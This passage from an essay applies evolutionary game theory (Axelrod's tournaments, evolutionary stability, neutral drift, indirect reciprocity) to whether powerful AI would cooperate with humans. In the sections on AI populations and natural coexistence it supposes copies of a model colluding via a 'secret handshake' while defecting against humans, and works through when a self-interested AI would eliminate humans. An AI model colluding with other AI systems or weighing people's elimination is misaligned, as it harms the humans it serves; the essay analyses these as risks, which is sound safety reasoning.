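Reciprocators do have an advantage in the size of the invasion they can withstand. Bendor and Swistak proved that no strategy can resist every invading group that makes up half the population. As δ approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate immediately come close to that limit. Any strategy that comes equally close must cooperate in all but a finite number of rounds of an endless game. ALLD is much easier to invade. At a δ of 0.9, tit-for-tat players can displace it if they make up more than about 6 per cent of the population, the same share that made grim trigger worth trying (own working).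 Bendor and Swistak concluded in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997) that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account was false, but that he was right to think retaliatory cooperators had an advantage.

This is probably the best evolutionary argument for optimism about reciprocity, but it applies to one invasion at a time. According to the encyclopedia, a series of small invasions can reduce the original strategy to less than half the population, and another invasion could then overthrow it.

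### What mistakes change

All these results assume that players always make the move they intend and see each other's moves correctly. Tit for tat depends heavily on this. If both players use it, one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation that only another accident can stop. In a long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.25, the average of our four payoffs.

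A more forgiving player can break the cycle. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after a defection. It forgives as often as it can without letting stingier strategies profit. The encyclopedia gives this rate as 25 per cent for our payoffs, but its own formula gives one third, which is also Brembs's figure.

Mistakes also break ties between strategies, because any history can then occur and a player's plan for an unlikely history affects its earnings. At a δ of 0.9, ALLC players earn more than tit-for-tat players in a tit-for-tat population because they don't prolong retaliation, so selection now favours them and they no longer need drift to spread (own working). Breaking ties makes plain tit for tat even less stable, but it can make other strategies fully stable.

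In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that when players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. A modified version of tit for tat meets this condition.

Under plain tit for tat, the threat to retaliate is not credible, because the victim of a defection would do better to forgive. The threat becomes credible if a player who defects by mistake atones by cooperating in the next round and accepting one retaliation without retaliating in turn. The victim then earns 5 in the round when it retaliates, and both players return to cooperation. At a δ of 0.9, retaliating is worth 32 to the victim and forgiving is worth 30 (own working).

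Mistakes allow reciprocity to be evolutionarily stable, but it is not the only stable outcome, because unconditional defection also passes Boyd's test.

Lorberbaum and his co-authors went further in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002). They suggested that the earlier impossibility results might be a technicality that relied on implausibly perfect players. In their model, nobody can cooperate with a probability below some small number e or above 1 − e. They looked at strategies that remember only the last round, and found that exactly three are evolutionarily stable when e is small enough:

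- ALLD, which nearly always defects.
- Grudge, which nearly always cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated, and otherwise nearly always defects.
- Pavlov, which nearly always cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move, and otherwise nearly always defects.

Tit for tat isn't among them. Grudge is nominally cooperative, but a single slip sets off a long stretch of mutual defection. If e is 1 per cent, two Grudge players cooperate with each other in only 0.5 per cent of rounds in the long run (own working).

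Pavlov recovers from a mistake within two rounds, but with our payoffs it is not a best reply to itself at any δ below 1, even without mistakes. A player who always defects against Pavlov earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. At a δ of 0.9 this is worth 31.1, more than the 30 from steady cooperation. If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, Pavlov would be a best reply to itself whenever δ was at least 0.5 (own working).

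Computer simulations are equally sensitive to assumptions about mistakes. The encyclopedia describes two series of simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which no player could be perfectly reliable. In the first, where players reacted only to the other player's last move, most runs ended in defection. If a strategy very close to tit for tat was present at the start, it overcame the defectors and then gave way to generous tit for tat. In the second, players could also react to their own last move, and about 90 per cent of runs reached steady cooperation, mostly with strategies close to Pavlov. Bruce Linster simulated the same kinds of strategy without mistakes, and only grim trigger generally grew to more than half of the population.

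### Why experts disagree about defection

Different authors have called ALLD evolutionarily stable, not evolutionarily stable, and the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Each description is correct for a particular model.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) makes the strongest claim. In its model, each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. ALLD needs one state and tit for tat needs two. Players prefer the machine with the higher average payoff over an endless game, and if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states.

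This preference for simplicity breaks ties in favour of ALLD. Among defectors, suspicious tit for tat behaves exactly like ALLD but needs an extra state, so it can no longer drift into the population. The same preference works against tit for tat. Among tit-for-tat players, ALLC earns just as much with only one state, so players have a reason to switch to it.

More complicated cooperative machines fail for a similar reason. For any machine with two or more states, another of the same size makes the same moves but ignores what its opponent does, and it ties with the original. Once it is present, ALLD is both a best reply to it and simpler. Volij also showed that if the number of states is limited, a population of players who keep choosing best replies to a sample of each other's past choices will end up always defecting.

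But a preference for simplicity doesn't always favour defection. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied the same machines in 1992 and found that in any equilibrium, as they defined it, the players cooperate in almost every round. Volij attributes the difference to the point at which players consider simplicity. His players switch to a simpler machine as soon as it earns the same against the established players. Binmore and Samuelson's players first compare average earnings across the whole population, including the rare meetings with newcomers, and consider simplicity only if those are equal. A machine that can punish newcomers may earn slightly more on average, in which case players prefer it despite its extra states.

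ALLD is also evolutionarily stable in the model in Heller (2015), *Instability of Equilibria with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, where every observation of the other player's action has some chance of being wrong and neither player knows what the other has observed. Cooperation can be an equilibrium too, but most of the known cooperative equilibria make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Always defecting is then also a best reply, and once a small group starts to do it, the whole population moves towards defection. The exceptions Heller lists are equilibria in which the players' observations are closely correlated or in which they tell each other in every round what they have seen. This suggests that humans and an AI trying to keep an agreement could find a shared record of what each side did more useful than two accurate but private ones.

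| Model | Is ALLD evolutionarily stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | Yes | Defection is strictly dominant |
| Repeated, all strategies allowed, no mistakes | No, only neutrally stable | Other strategies behave identically among defectors |
| Repeated, with mistakes (Boyd) | Yes, but so is a modified tit for tat | Plans to cooperate are sometimes carried out, at a cost |
| Repeated, with private and imperfect observation (Heller) | Yes, while many cooperative equilibria are unstable | ALLD is the only best reply to itself |
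| Repeated, no mistakes, ties go to the simpler machine (Volij) | Yes, and nothing else is | Every strategy that ties with ALLD is more complex |

### A way out of every equilibrium

García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that, in the model without mistakes, ties can undermine every equilibrium when δ is high enough, so a population may never settle down. In what they call an indirect invasion, a neutral newcomer drifts in and gives an advantage to a second newcomer that could not have invaded by itself. For example, ALLC can drift into a population playing tit for tat, which then lets ALLD invade.

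Populations can escape from defection in the same way. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the path out of ALLD begins with suspicious tit for tat, which behaves like ALLD as long as nobody cooperates. The second newcomer cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's last move. Suspicious tit for tat responds to this opening by cooperating from the second round on. At a δ of 0.9, the second newcomer gains ground once suspicious tit for tat makes up about 10 per cent of the population (own working). Defectors could gain ground among reciprocators only once ALLC reached 44 per cent, so on these two paths a move towards cooperation takes less drift to start than a move away from it.

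Drift is slow in a large population. In a population of 1,000 with neutral selection, the descendants of one ALLC player have about a 1 in 440 chance of reaching 44 per cent of the population (own working). But if mutation keeps producing ALLC players, the descendants of one of them will eventually reach that share.

García and van Veelen tested the theory with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 automata, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.75. The simulation worked like this:

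1. The population typically starts with everyone playing ALLD.
2. The program pairs the automata at random, and each pair plays a repeated game of random length.
3. It draws a new generation, in which an automaton's expected number of copies is proportional to its payoff.
4. Each new automaton has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating. A mutation adds or removes a state, changes the move attached to a state, or changes which state comes next.
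5. The cycle repeats for a large number of generations.

The automata could have any number of states, so mutation could eventually turn any automaton into any other. To distinguish real transitions from the constant appearance of mutants, García and van Veelen classified each population by the strategies that made up at least 90 per cent of it. They also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, and used it to check whether a common strategy was an equilibrium.

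Average payoffs rose and fell as the populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at equilibria, but never stayed at one permanently. Indirect invasions caused more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of about 1,000.

Earlier simulations may have made cooperation look more durable than it is because they were too short. In David Fogel's 1993 simulation, cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but most runs lasted only 200 generations. García and van Veelen consider that too few to see whether cooperation later collapses.

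### Would cleverer players be more stable?

García and van Veelen argue that greater cognitive sophistication would not remove the cycles. Their theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including some that no computer could carry out, so some neutral newcomer can drift into a population however clever the strategy it uses. The theorem would also apply to an AI that remembered every past move and modelled its opponents perfectly.

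This is a fair conclusion from their model, but the model leaves out mistakes. Boyd's modified tit for tat is stable because newcomers that would otherwise tie with it score lower when players make mistakes. In practice, mistakes may not be enough to prevent cycles. In 1991, Kristian Lindgren found cycles in simulations where players sometimes made mistakes, though he limited their memory to the last five moves.

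We also can't infer from the existence of cycles how much cooperation there will be. A population could cooperate for a million generations, defect for a hundred, and then recover. García and van Veelen think the balance depends mainly on mutation, because the kinds of new strategies that appear determine which paths a population is likely to take. They accept that cognition could matter by affecting how players discover new strategies. Intelligent players might search for a way to exploit unconditional cooperators and find it much sooner than random mutation would. They might also notice that their population had become too trusting and correct this before anyone took advantage.

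### Populations of AI systems

For AI, the "population" could be all the systems that firms use to deal with customers and each other. A newcomer would be a new model or a retrained version of an old one. Selection would happen when firms copied the systems that earned the most and retired the rest. The same terms can describe the training of a single model, where the population is the model's possible ways of behaving and training reinforces the ones that score well.

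Neutral drift could plausibly occur among AI agents too. Suppose firms use AI agents to negotiate with each other, and all the agents reciprocate. Since nobody defects, no agent's results depend on whether it would retaliate. A developer who retrains an agent to be faster or more polite could accidentally remove its tendency to retaliate without affecting its results. After enough such changes, a firm with a defecting agent could exploit most of the others. Developers could guard against this by staging defections in tests to weed out agents that don't retaliate, just as occasional defectors keep ALLC rare in a population of tit-for-tat players.

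People can also become too trusting. An estimated 40 per cent of those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment cooperated unconditionally. If that share had been over 56 per cent and the rest had played tit for tat, an AI that always defected would have earned more than one that always cooperated (own calculation).

The analogy with evolution fails in several ways, however. One is that AI newcomers need not be rare. If an update turned 95 per cent of systems into defectors at once, only 5 per cent would still be reciprocators, and they need 6 per cent to survive at a δ of 0.9 (own working). On the other hand, cycles that depend on drift can take thousands of generations, and a company may release only a few generations of a model in a year.

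Firms also don't select AI systems by their payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that concedes too much in negotiations could still sell well because customers like it, and a firm that feared a lawsuit might withdraw a profitable agent that cheated people. Selection of this kind could make cooperation more or less stable than the models predict.

Finally, firms select among AI systems, and humans are not part of that population. A strategy could spread because it does well against other AI systems, even if it treats people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "secret handshake", in which newcomers to a population of defectors cooperate with anyone who gives a certain signal and defect against everyone else. The newcomers take over even when each game has only one round, although others can later imitate the signal and exploit them. Copies of the same AI model might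 recognise each other easily, and could cooperate reliably with each other while defecting against humans.

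## Has game theory proved that cooperation is the best policy for an AI?

People who say that game theory favours cooperation are usually thinking of two computer tournaments. Axelrod (1984) describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* how he invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against each other for points. Tit for tat won both tournaments. But winning a tournament doesn't make a strategy dominant, an equilibrium or evolutionarily stable.

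### The two tournaments

Game theorists from five disciplines submitted 14 programs to the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, in games of 200 rounds with our payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of luck. Each program in a game would score 600 points if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit for tat, which averaged 504 points a game.

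Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, though for this tournament he ignored defections in the last few rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well largely because each scored about 600 points against every other nice program, and there were enough of them for these scores to raise their averages.

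Tit for tat was not an equilibrium strategy in these games, because they had a fixed length. A program could have scored two more points against it by copying it until the last round and then defecting (own calculation).

For the second tournament, Axelrod sent every entrant a detailed analysis of the first. He received 62 programs from six countries, written by people from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of evolutionary biology. Each game now had a 0.35 per cent chance of ending after every round, so nobody could plan for the last round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and nobody else did, although the rules allowed it. Tit for tat won with an average of 434.7 points, just ahead of the runner-up's 433.9.

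Axelrod proves early in the book that, if the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. He repeats this after describing both of tit for tat's victories. He claims instead that tit for tat is robust, meaning that it does well against many different mixtures of opponents.

### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a game, because it defects only in the round after its opponent has defected and so never defects more often than its opponent does. With our payoffs, it finishes 5 points behind if the opponent defects in the last round, and level otherwise (own working).

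One of tit for tat's opponents, JOSS, played the same strategy except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. In a game that Axelrod prints in full, JOSS first did this in round 6, and the two programs began to take turns retaliating. JOSS's next unprovoked defection came in round 25, and after that both programs defected for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each program would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

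A tournament adds up the points from all the games, so a program can lose or draw every game and still come first. A small example shows this, and also how much the result depends on who enters. Suppose three programs play 200-round games against each other and against copies of themselves. Tit for tat and ALLD (always defect) take part both times, but the third program changes. The total scores are (own working):

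| Third program | Tit for tat | Third program's score | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1,399 | 1,399 | 608 |
| ALLC (always cooperate) | 1,399 | 1,200 | 1,404 |

ALLD, which always defects, never loses a game in either tournament. It comes last in the first tournament because both its opponents retaliate. Replacing one of them with an unconditional cooperator in the second tournament puts ALLD first, even though tit for tat's score does not change.

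### How the ranking changes with the entrants

Axelrod found that tit for two tats, which is more forgiving than tit for tat, would have won the first tournament with an average score of 532. He had sent it to the entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it came 24th. Some people had written programs for that tournament to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, TESTER, defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it soon began defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punishes.

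The results of a program called DOWNING may be more relevant to AI, because it estimated how its opponent would respond and then chose whatever would earn the most in the long run. It began by assuming that opponents wouldn't respond to its behaviour, so it defected in the first two rounds, provoked many of them and finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that if it had started with the opposite assumption, it would have won easily, with an average of 542. Two people entered this more optimistic version in the second tournament, and it finished in the bottom half, partly because TESTER exploited it. How well a program that reasons about its opponents does can therefore depend on both its initial assumptions and the opponents it faces.

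Axelrod tested tit for tat's robustness by recalculating the second tournament six times, each time giving one type of opponent five times as much weight. Tit for tat won five of these and came second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament. This is good evidence that tit for tat's victory wasn't a fluke, though all six recalculations used the same programs.

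He also simulated a long series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top 15 that wasn't nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Then its victims began to disappear, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had died out too and tit for tat was the most common program. An AI that depends on exploiting others could fail in the same way if its victims are driven out and nothing replaces them. But no new strategies could appear in this simulation, and populations with mutation can keep cycling between cooperation and defection.

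A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter, so Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran tournaments between all possible strategies of a given kind, such as the 32 deterministic strategies that respond only to the previous round. ALLD, which always defects, won the round robin among these 32 because many of them don't retaliate effectively. On average, the 32 cooperate with ALLD half the time in the long run, so it earns 3 points a round, as much as it would get from constant mutual cooperation (own working). But when successful strategies could multiply, the strategies ALLD exploited dwindled and it fell behind, while grim trigger, tit for tat and Pavlov did well.

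In a larger evolutionary contest with 62 strategies, Mathieu and Delahaye found three winners, none of them tit for tat. One, gradual, responds to an opponent's first defection with one defection, to the second with two, and so on, and cooperates twice after each punishment to restore peace. Another, mem2, switches between tit for tat, tit for two tats and ALLD (always defect) depending on the last two rounds. The third, grim trigger, had been the lowest-scoring nice program in Axelrod's first tournament.

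Newer strategies continue to outcompete existing ones. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) report in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* that a program that models other players' minds did so in an evolutionary contest and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions.

Across these studies, strategies that cooperate and also retaliate tend to do well once easily exploited strategies have disappeared. An AI could reasonably take this as a reason to cooperate with people who will respond to how it treats them, but not as a reason to cooperate with people who will trust it whatever it does.

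### What Axelrod proved

Some writers on AI nonetheless say game theory has proven that cooperation is optimal. At its strongest, their argument is that a player who doesn't know whom it will meet should be nice, forgiving, retaliatory and clear, because reciprocal cooperation can spread in a hostile world and survive there once established. They conclude that a superintelligence, which would know these results as well as we do, should cooperate even with weaker partners. Some add that it should fear meeting something stronger than itself.

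The four virtues come from Axelrod's analysis of why tit for tat won. They are observations about his tournaments, not theorems. He did prove several theorems as well, and the main ones make these claims:

| Theorem | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| If the future counts enough, no strategy is best against every opponent | Denies that any strategy is dominant |
| Tit for tat is a best reply to itself if the future counts enough | Equilibrium |
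| ALLD is always a best reply to itself | Equilibrium |
| A nice strategy can be a best reply to itself only if the very first defection may provoke it | Condition for an equilibrium |
| A small cluster of tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors | Invasion |
| If no single newcomer can invade a nice strategy, no cluster can | Resistance to invasion |

The theorems cover players who meet in pairs, recognise each other and remember their past games. The players can't make binding promises, change each other's payoffs, leave the game or eliminate each other. The first theorem in the table shows that cooperation can't be a player's best policy against every partner.

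The last two theorems are the best support for the optimists, because they show an asymmetry between cooperation and defection. At a δ of 0.9, tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors even if only about 5 per cent of their games are with each other. A cluster of defectors can't spread among tit-for-tat players in the same way, because defectors who meet each other earn less than cooperators do. Axelrod concluded that social evolution has a ratchet, meaning that cooperation is not reversed once it is established. Although the asymmetry is real, later work on neutral drift has shown that established cooperation can still break down.

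The theorems show that cooperation can happen, but not that it must. Hofstadter (1983), who popularised the first tournament in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, wrote that Axelrod had demonstrated "rigorously and definitively" that cooperation *can* emerge among egoists. He also wrote that the question of the best strategy had no universal answer. An optimist who says that cooperation is optimal is therefore claiming more than either Hofstadter or Axelrod did.

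Economists also use "optimal" in another sense, which may add to the confusion. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In our table, mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal and mutual defection is not. But exploitation is also Pareto-optimal, because when one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, any change leaves the exploiter worse off. So Pareto-optimality gives no reason to prefer cooperation to exploitation, and it doesn't predict what either player will choose.

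Axelrod also warned that cooperation between players need not be good for anyone else. Firms that fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. A proof that AI systems would cooperate could therefore be bad news for humans if the systems' partners were other AI systems.

### Does Kantian behaviour win in the long run?

A related claim is that Kantian players, who act as they would want everyone to act, eventually beat all others. People who make this claim sometimes call such a player *homo moralis*, a name that comes from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. Their 2013 theorem about which preferences can survive evolution supports a much more limited conclusion.

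*Homo moralis* is partly selfish and partly Kantian. It cares about the payoff it will actually get, but also about the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. If κ is the weight it gives to the second consideration, the value it places on using strategy s against strategy t is

(1 − κ) u(s, t) + κ u(s, s).

A player is purely self-interested when κ is 0 and purely Kantian when κ is 1. In our one-round table, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. If we leave out random moves, cooperation is therefore dominant when κ is above one half (own working).

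Alger and Weibull asked which value of κ would survive in a population where players can't see each other's preferences and players with higher payoffs become more common. They found that it depends on the index of assortativity, σ, which is roughly the chance that a player with rare new preferences is paired with another player who shares them. With random pairing in a large population, σ is 0. Between siblings who each inherit a trait from one parent at random, it is one half. Under certain technical conditions, the stable degree of morality is κ = σ, and preferences that lead to different behaviour are unstable.

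The formula above helps to explain why. Suppose nearly everyone uses strategy t and a few newcomers use s. A newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ and an established player otherwise, so it earns (1 − σ) u(s, t) + σ u(s, s) on average. This is what *homo moralis* maximises when κ equals σ. If t itself maximises this average, no newcomer can do better by using another strategy. In our table, for example, newcomers who defect among cooperators earn 5 − 4σ, which is more than 3 when σ is below one half (own working).

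So under the theorem, pure Kantians are stable only when players always meet others of their own type. When matching is random, self-interest is stable instead, and a self-interested player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma.

This makes it an odd theorem to cite as reassurance about AI. Copies of one AI model might deal with each other often enough for σ to be high among them, and some morality towards each other could then be stable. The theorem concerns a single population, so it doesn't strictly apply to dealings between AIs and humans. But an AI's partner in those dealings is never another AI of the same kind, so the theorem's reasoning suggests that σ would be 0 and that selection would not favour AIs that are moral towards us (own working). A self-interested AI might still cooperate with humans in a repeated game because they would reciprocate, but this is the ordinary argument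 from equilibrium and doesn't depend on Kantian morality.

### From the Golden Rule to a prediction

The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. Some optimists about AI argue that following it is a Nash equilibrium among intelligent agents who deal with each other repeatedly. People in many cultures have discovered the rule, and more intelligent people and animals often seem more cooperative. The optimists conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AI should also discover and adopt the rule, and that the AI to worry about is one that isn't intelligent enough to do so.

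Whether the premise is true depends on what the rule means. Almost any player would like others to cooperate with it whatever it does. If it treats them as it would like to be treated, it will cooperate unconditionally, and two unconditional cooperators are never in equilibrium. Tit for tat can be in equilibrium, but it follows a different rule, which is to treat others as they have just treated you. On a Kantian reading, you choose the strategy you would want everyone to use. That doesn't settle whether the premise is true either, because in a game without mistakes, everyone earns 3 a round whether they all use tit for tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation.

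If the optimist means reciprocity, an intelligent AI could work out that reciprocity is an equilibrium, but it would also find the many other equilibria that the folk theorem allows. The argument must also show that the AI would expect us to play the cooperative equilibrium rather than one of the others. Intelligence helps a player find the best reply to what it expects the other player to do, but it doesn't determine which expectations the two will share.

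Evidence about the particular relationship might supply this step. In a long relationship, even a small chance that humans will reciprocate can make cooperation worth trying, and the AI would have reason to expect more than a small chance if humans had a record of keeping agreements with AI systems and punishing violations. This would be a good argument, but it would depend on what humans do and how long the relationship is likely to last, so making the AI cleverer wouldn't by itself make it cooperate.

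A cleverer AI could also cooperate less, because it is more likely to notice when its partner cooperates unconditionally or when a game is too short for reciprocity to benefit it.

The entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had an even better opportunity to discover reciprocity than this argument requires, because he had told them that tit for tat had won and why. Yet 23 of the 62 programs were not nice. The people who wrote them had concluded from the same report that if others were going to be nice and forgiving, exploiting them might score more points. They were mostly wrong, since 14 of the top 15 programs were nice. But they had misjudged what the other entrants would do, and a more intelligent player with little evidence about its opponents could make the same mistake.

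The link between intelligence and cooperation in people and animals is weak evidence for the missing step. Humans share a biology and social emotions, and most depend on people who can respond to bad treatment. Clever people may cooperate more because they foresee the consequences of not cooperating, but an AI might not face the same consequences. Even among people, cooperation on equal terms isn't guaranteed. Axelrod describes how visible features such as sex, age and skin colour can lead to stable hierarchies, in which those at the bottom gain nothing by rebelling if the future matters enough to them. It would often be just as easy to tell a human from an AI.

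### The argument from coexistence in nature

Other optimists point to biology, where creatures with conflicting aims usually coexist, even when their power is very unequal. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and generally leave the young monkeys alone. Humans could harm bees but benefit from having them pollinate crops. We mostly avoid jellyfish, and most of us ignore plankton. On this view, nature is full of peaceful "equilibria" of mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and catastrophe is rare. If so, even an AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us.

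In this argument, "equilibrium" means a balance that observers can see, not a pair of best replies. We can see two species living side by side without knowing what each could gain by behaving differently or how the other would respond.

The wolves and monkeys may well be in equilibrium in the stricter sense. One hypothesis is that the wolves find rodents more easily among the monkeys, while the monkeys gain some protection from other predators. If the monkeys would drive away a wolf that took their young, the wolf would lose future hunting among them for one meal. Leaving the young alone would then be a best reply to the monkeys' tolerance.

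Axelrod discusses a human case with better evidence: in the trenches of the First World War, enemy soldiers often avoided harming each other between major battles, against their commanders' orders. In one quiet sector, the French fired two shots for every one they received but never fired first. Their restraint depended on the enemy's and included a clear threat. It was possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Coexistence between enemies can therefore be an equilibrium, but we know this was one because we know what each side would have done if the other had started shooting.

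Plankton have no strategy for dealing with us. We would ignore them whatever they did, so our indifference is closer to a dominant strategy than to one side of an equilibrium. It would end if we found a profitable use for the space they occupy, just as people's indifference to many rainforest species ended when they wanted the land. If an AI ignored humans only because we weren't in its way, our actions would not be keeping the peace.

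Even a true equilibrium can end when conditions change. In a chapter written with the biologist W. D. Hamilton, Axelrod suggests that an organism living in a host may turn from helping it to exploiting it once the relationship is unlikely to continue. Gut bacteria that are normally harmless or even useful can contribute to deadly infections when an injury perforates the gut. This example doesn't clearly prove the theory, because a perforation also lets bacteria into parts of the body where they do more damage. Still, a long record of coexistence is weak evidence of how the stronger party will behave once it no longer expects to need the weaker one.

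### Are catastrophes rare enough to be reassuring?

Most pairs of species probably do each other little direct harm, but most pairs also hardly interact. The frequency of harmless relationships is therefore a poor reason to expect the same of humans and AI, even if the argument doesn't rely on equilibria. Including thousands of kinds of plankton in the count doesn't help us predict what happens when a powerful species wants something that a weaker one has.

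Suppose that 99 out of 100 pairs of species don't compete for anything important, and that in half of the remaining pairs one species wipes out the other. Only one pair in 200 then ends in extinction, but for a species competing with a stronger one, the risk is 50 per cent (own working). Whether humans and an AI would compete depends on the AI's goals and how much land, energy and material it would need to achieve them.

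The count is also biased towards survivors, since we can't observe a balance between a living species and an extinct one. The closest relatives of modern humans, such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct. Researchers disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible, but these extinctions are surely more relevant than our relationship with plankton.

One objection is that an AI would be far more powerful than anything in nature. Optimists reply that greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also easier for it to avoid us or work with us. They therefore see no reason why greater capability should change the relative likelihood of these outcomes.

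Greater capability could lead a self-interested AI to eliminate humans, even if it reduces the losses from eliminating them and from working around them in the same proportion. Let b be what the AI would gain from having humans out of the way, e what it would lose by eliminating them and a what it would lose by working around them. Elimination is the better choice for the AI if b is greater than e − a. With b at 10, e at 100 and a at 20, the AI leaves humans alone, because by eliminating them it would lose 80 more and gain only 10. If greater capability divides both losses by ten, the AI would lose only 8 more by eliminating humans and still gain 10, so it eliminates them (own working).

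A more capable AI might also gain less from removing us, for example because it had found better energy sources than ours. If the AI were better off with humans than without them, b would be negative. Then, as long as eliminating us remained harder than coexisting with us, making both easier would never give the AI a reason to eliminate us. The optimists' conclusion could therefore be right, but they would have to show that an AI would have a lasting reason to want humans around, or at least very little to gain from our absence.

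## Would a powerful AI spare the weak for fear of someone stronger?

Reciprocity protects only those who can reward or punish the other party, and humans may be unable to do either to a much stronger AI. Some optimists think a third party could do it for us. However powerful an AI becomes, it may one day meet something stronger, such as an older AI from another civilisation, and it would then want the strong to spare the weak. They conclude that it should treat us as it hopes the stronger party will treat it. In another version, the stronger party is whoever built the AI, who may be running it in a simulation to see how it behaves.

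### A chain of civilisations

One optimist presents the argument as a game. Civilisation B discovers civilisation A, which is much weaker and can't retaliate. If B is selfish, it gets 3 and A gets 0. If B is kind, each gets 2. Later a still stronger civilisation, C, discovers B and faces the same choice, then D discovers C, and so on. A civilisation that plays both roles gets 2 + 2 = 4 if everyone is kind and 3 + 0 = 3 if everyone is selfish.

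The optimist says that this game has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, everyone is always selfish. In the other, each civilisation treats the next weaker one at least as well as that civilisation treated the one below it, and B, which has no record of A's behaviour to go by, is kind to A.

Universal selfishness is an equilibrium, because kindness lowers a civilisation's payoff by 1 and brings no later benefit if stronger civilisations will be selfish anyway. To check the other claim, let p be the chance that a stronger civilisation turns up. If B is kind to A, it gets 2 now and expects 2p later. If B is selfish, it gets 3 now and nothing later. Kindness is at least as good if 2 + 2p ≥ 3, which means p ≥ 1/2 (own working). The optimist assumes that p is very high, in which case universal kindness is a Nash equilibrium.

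The rule isn't subgame-perfect, though, unless p is exactly 1/2. Suppose B has been selfish to A, and C arrives. The prospect of C being selfish to B was supposed to deter this. But D will judge C by how C treats B, so C gets 3 by punishing B and expects 2 + 2p by sparing it. C does better to spare B whenever p is above 1/2, and is indifferent when p is exactly 1/2. If p is above 1/2, B can work this out in advance, take its 3 from A and expect C to be kind anyway (own working). Kindness is worthwhile only if a good name is valuable, and in that case nobody will give up their good name to punish a wrongdoer.

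### Punishing without losing one's good name

The same problem arises in research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In the usual model, strangers meet in pairs, and one of them can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, your reputation rises whenever you help and falls whenever you refuse, even if you refuse someone who doesn't help others.

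*A tale of two defectors* (2003) shows that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity when people make errors, but that indirect reciprocity is evolutionarily stable under a rule called standing. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone else in good standing, so people keep their good standing when they refuse to help someone in bad standing.

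If D judges C by this rule, C's expected payoffs are (own working):

| | C is kind to B | C is selfish to B |
|---|---|---|
| **B is in good standing** | 2 + 2p | 3 |
| **B is in bad standing** | 2 + 2p | 3 + 2p |

C now has a reason to punish B if B is in bad standing, and to spare B if B is in good standing and p is at least 1/2. Universal kindness is then subgame-perfect (own working). So fear of the strong can support kindness to the weak, as the optimist claimed, but the rule needs to excuse those who punish.

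### Would humans be in good standing?

Standing protects only those who have treated the weak well, and we keep weaker animals on factory farms. A stronger civilisation that held this against us could decide that an AI did nothing wrong by harming us.

Someone stronger might even think worse of an AI that spared us, if they saw humans as wrongdoers. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms, now known as the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable when reputations are simply good or bad. According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, all eight allow someone with a good reputation to refuse to help a wrongdoer, and under four of them it is wrong for that person to help. All eight also allow wrongdoers to recover their reputation by helping someone who has a good one, so humanity might be able to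 recover from a bad record.

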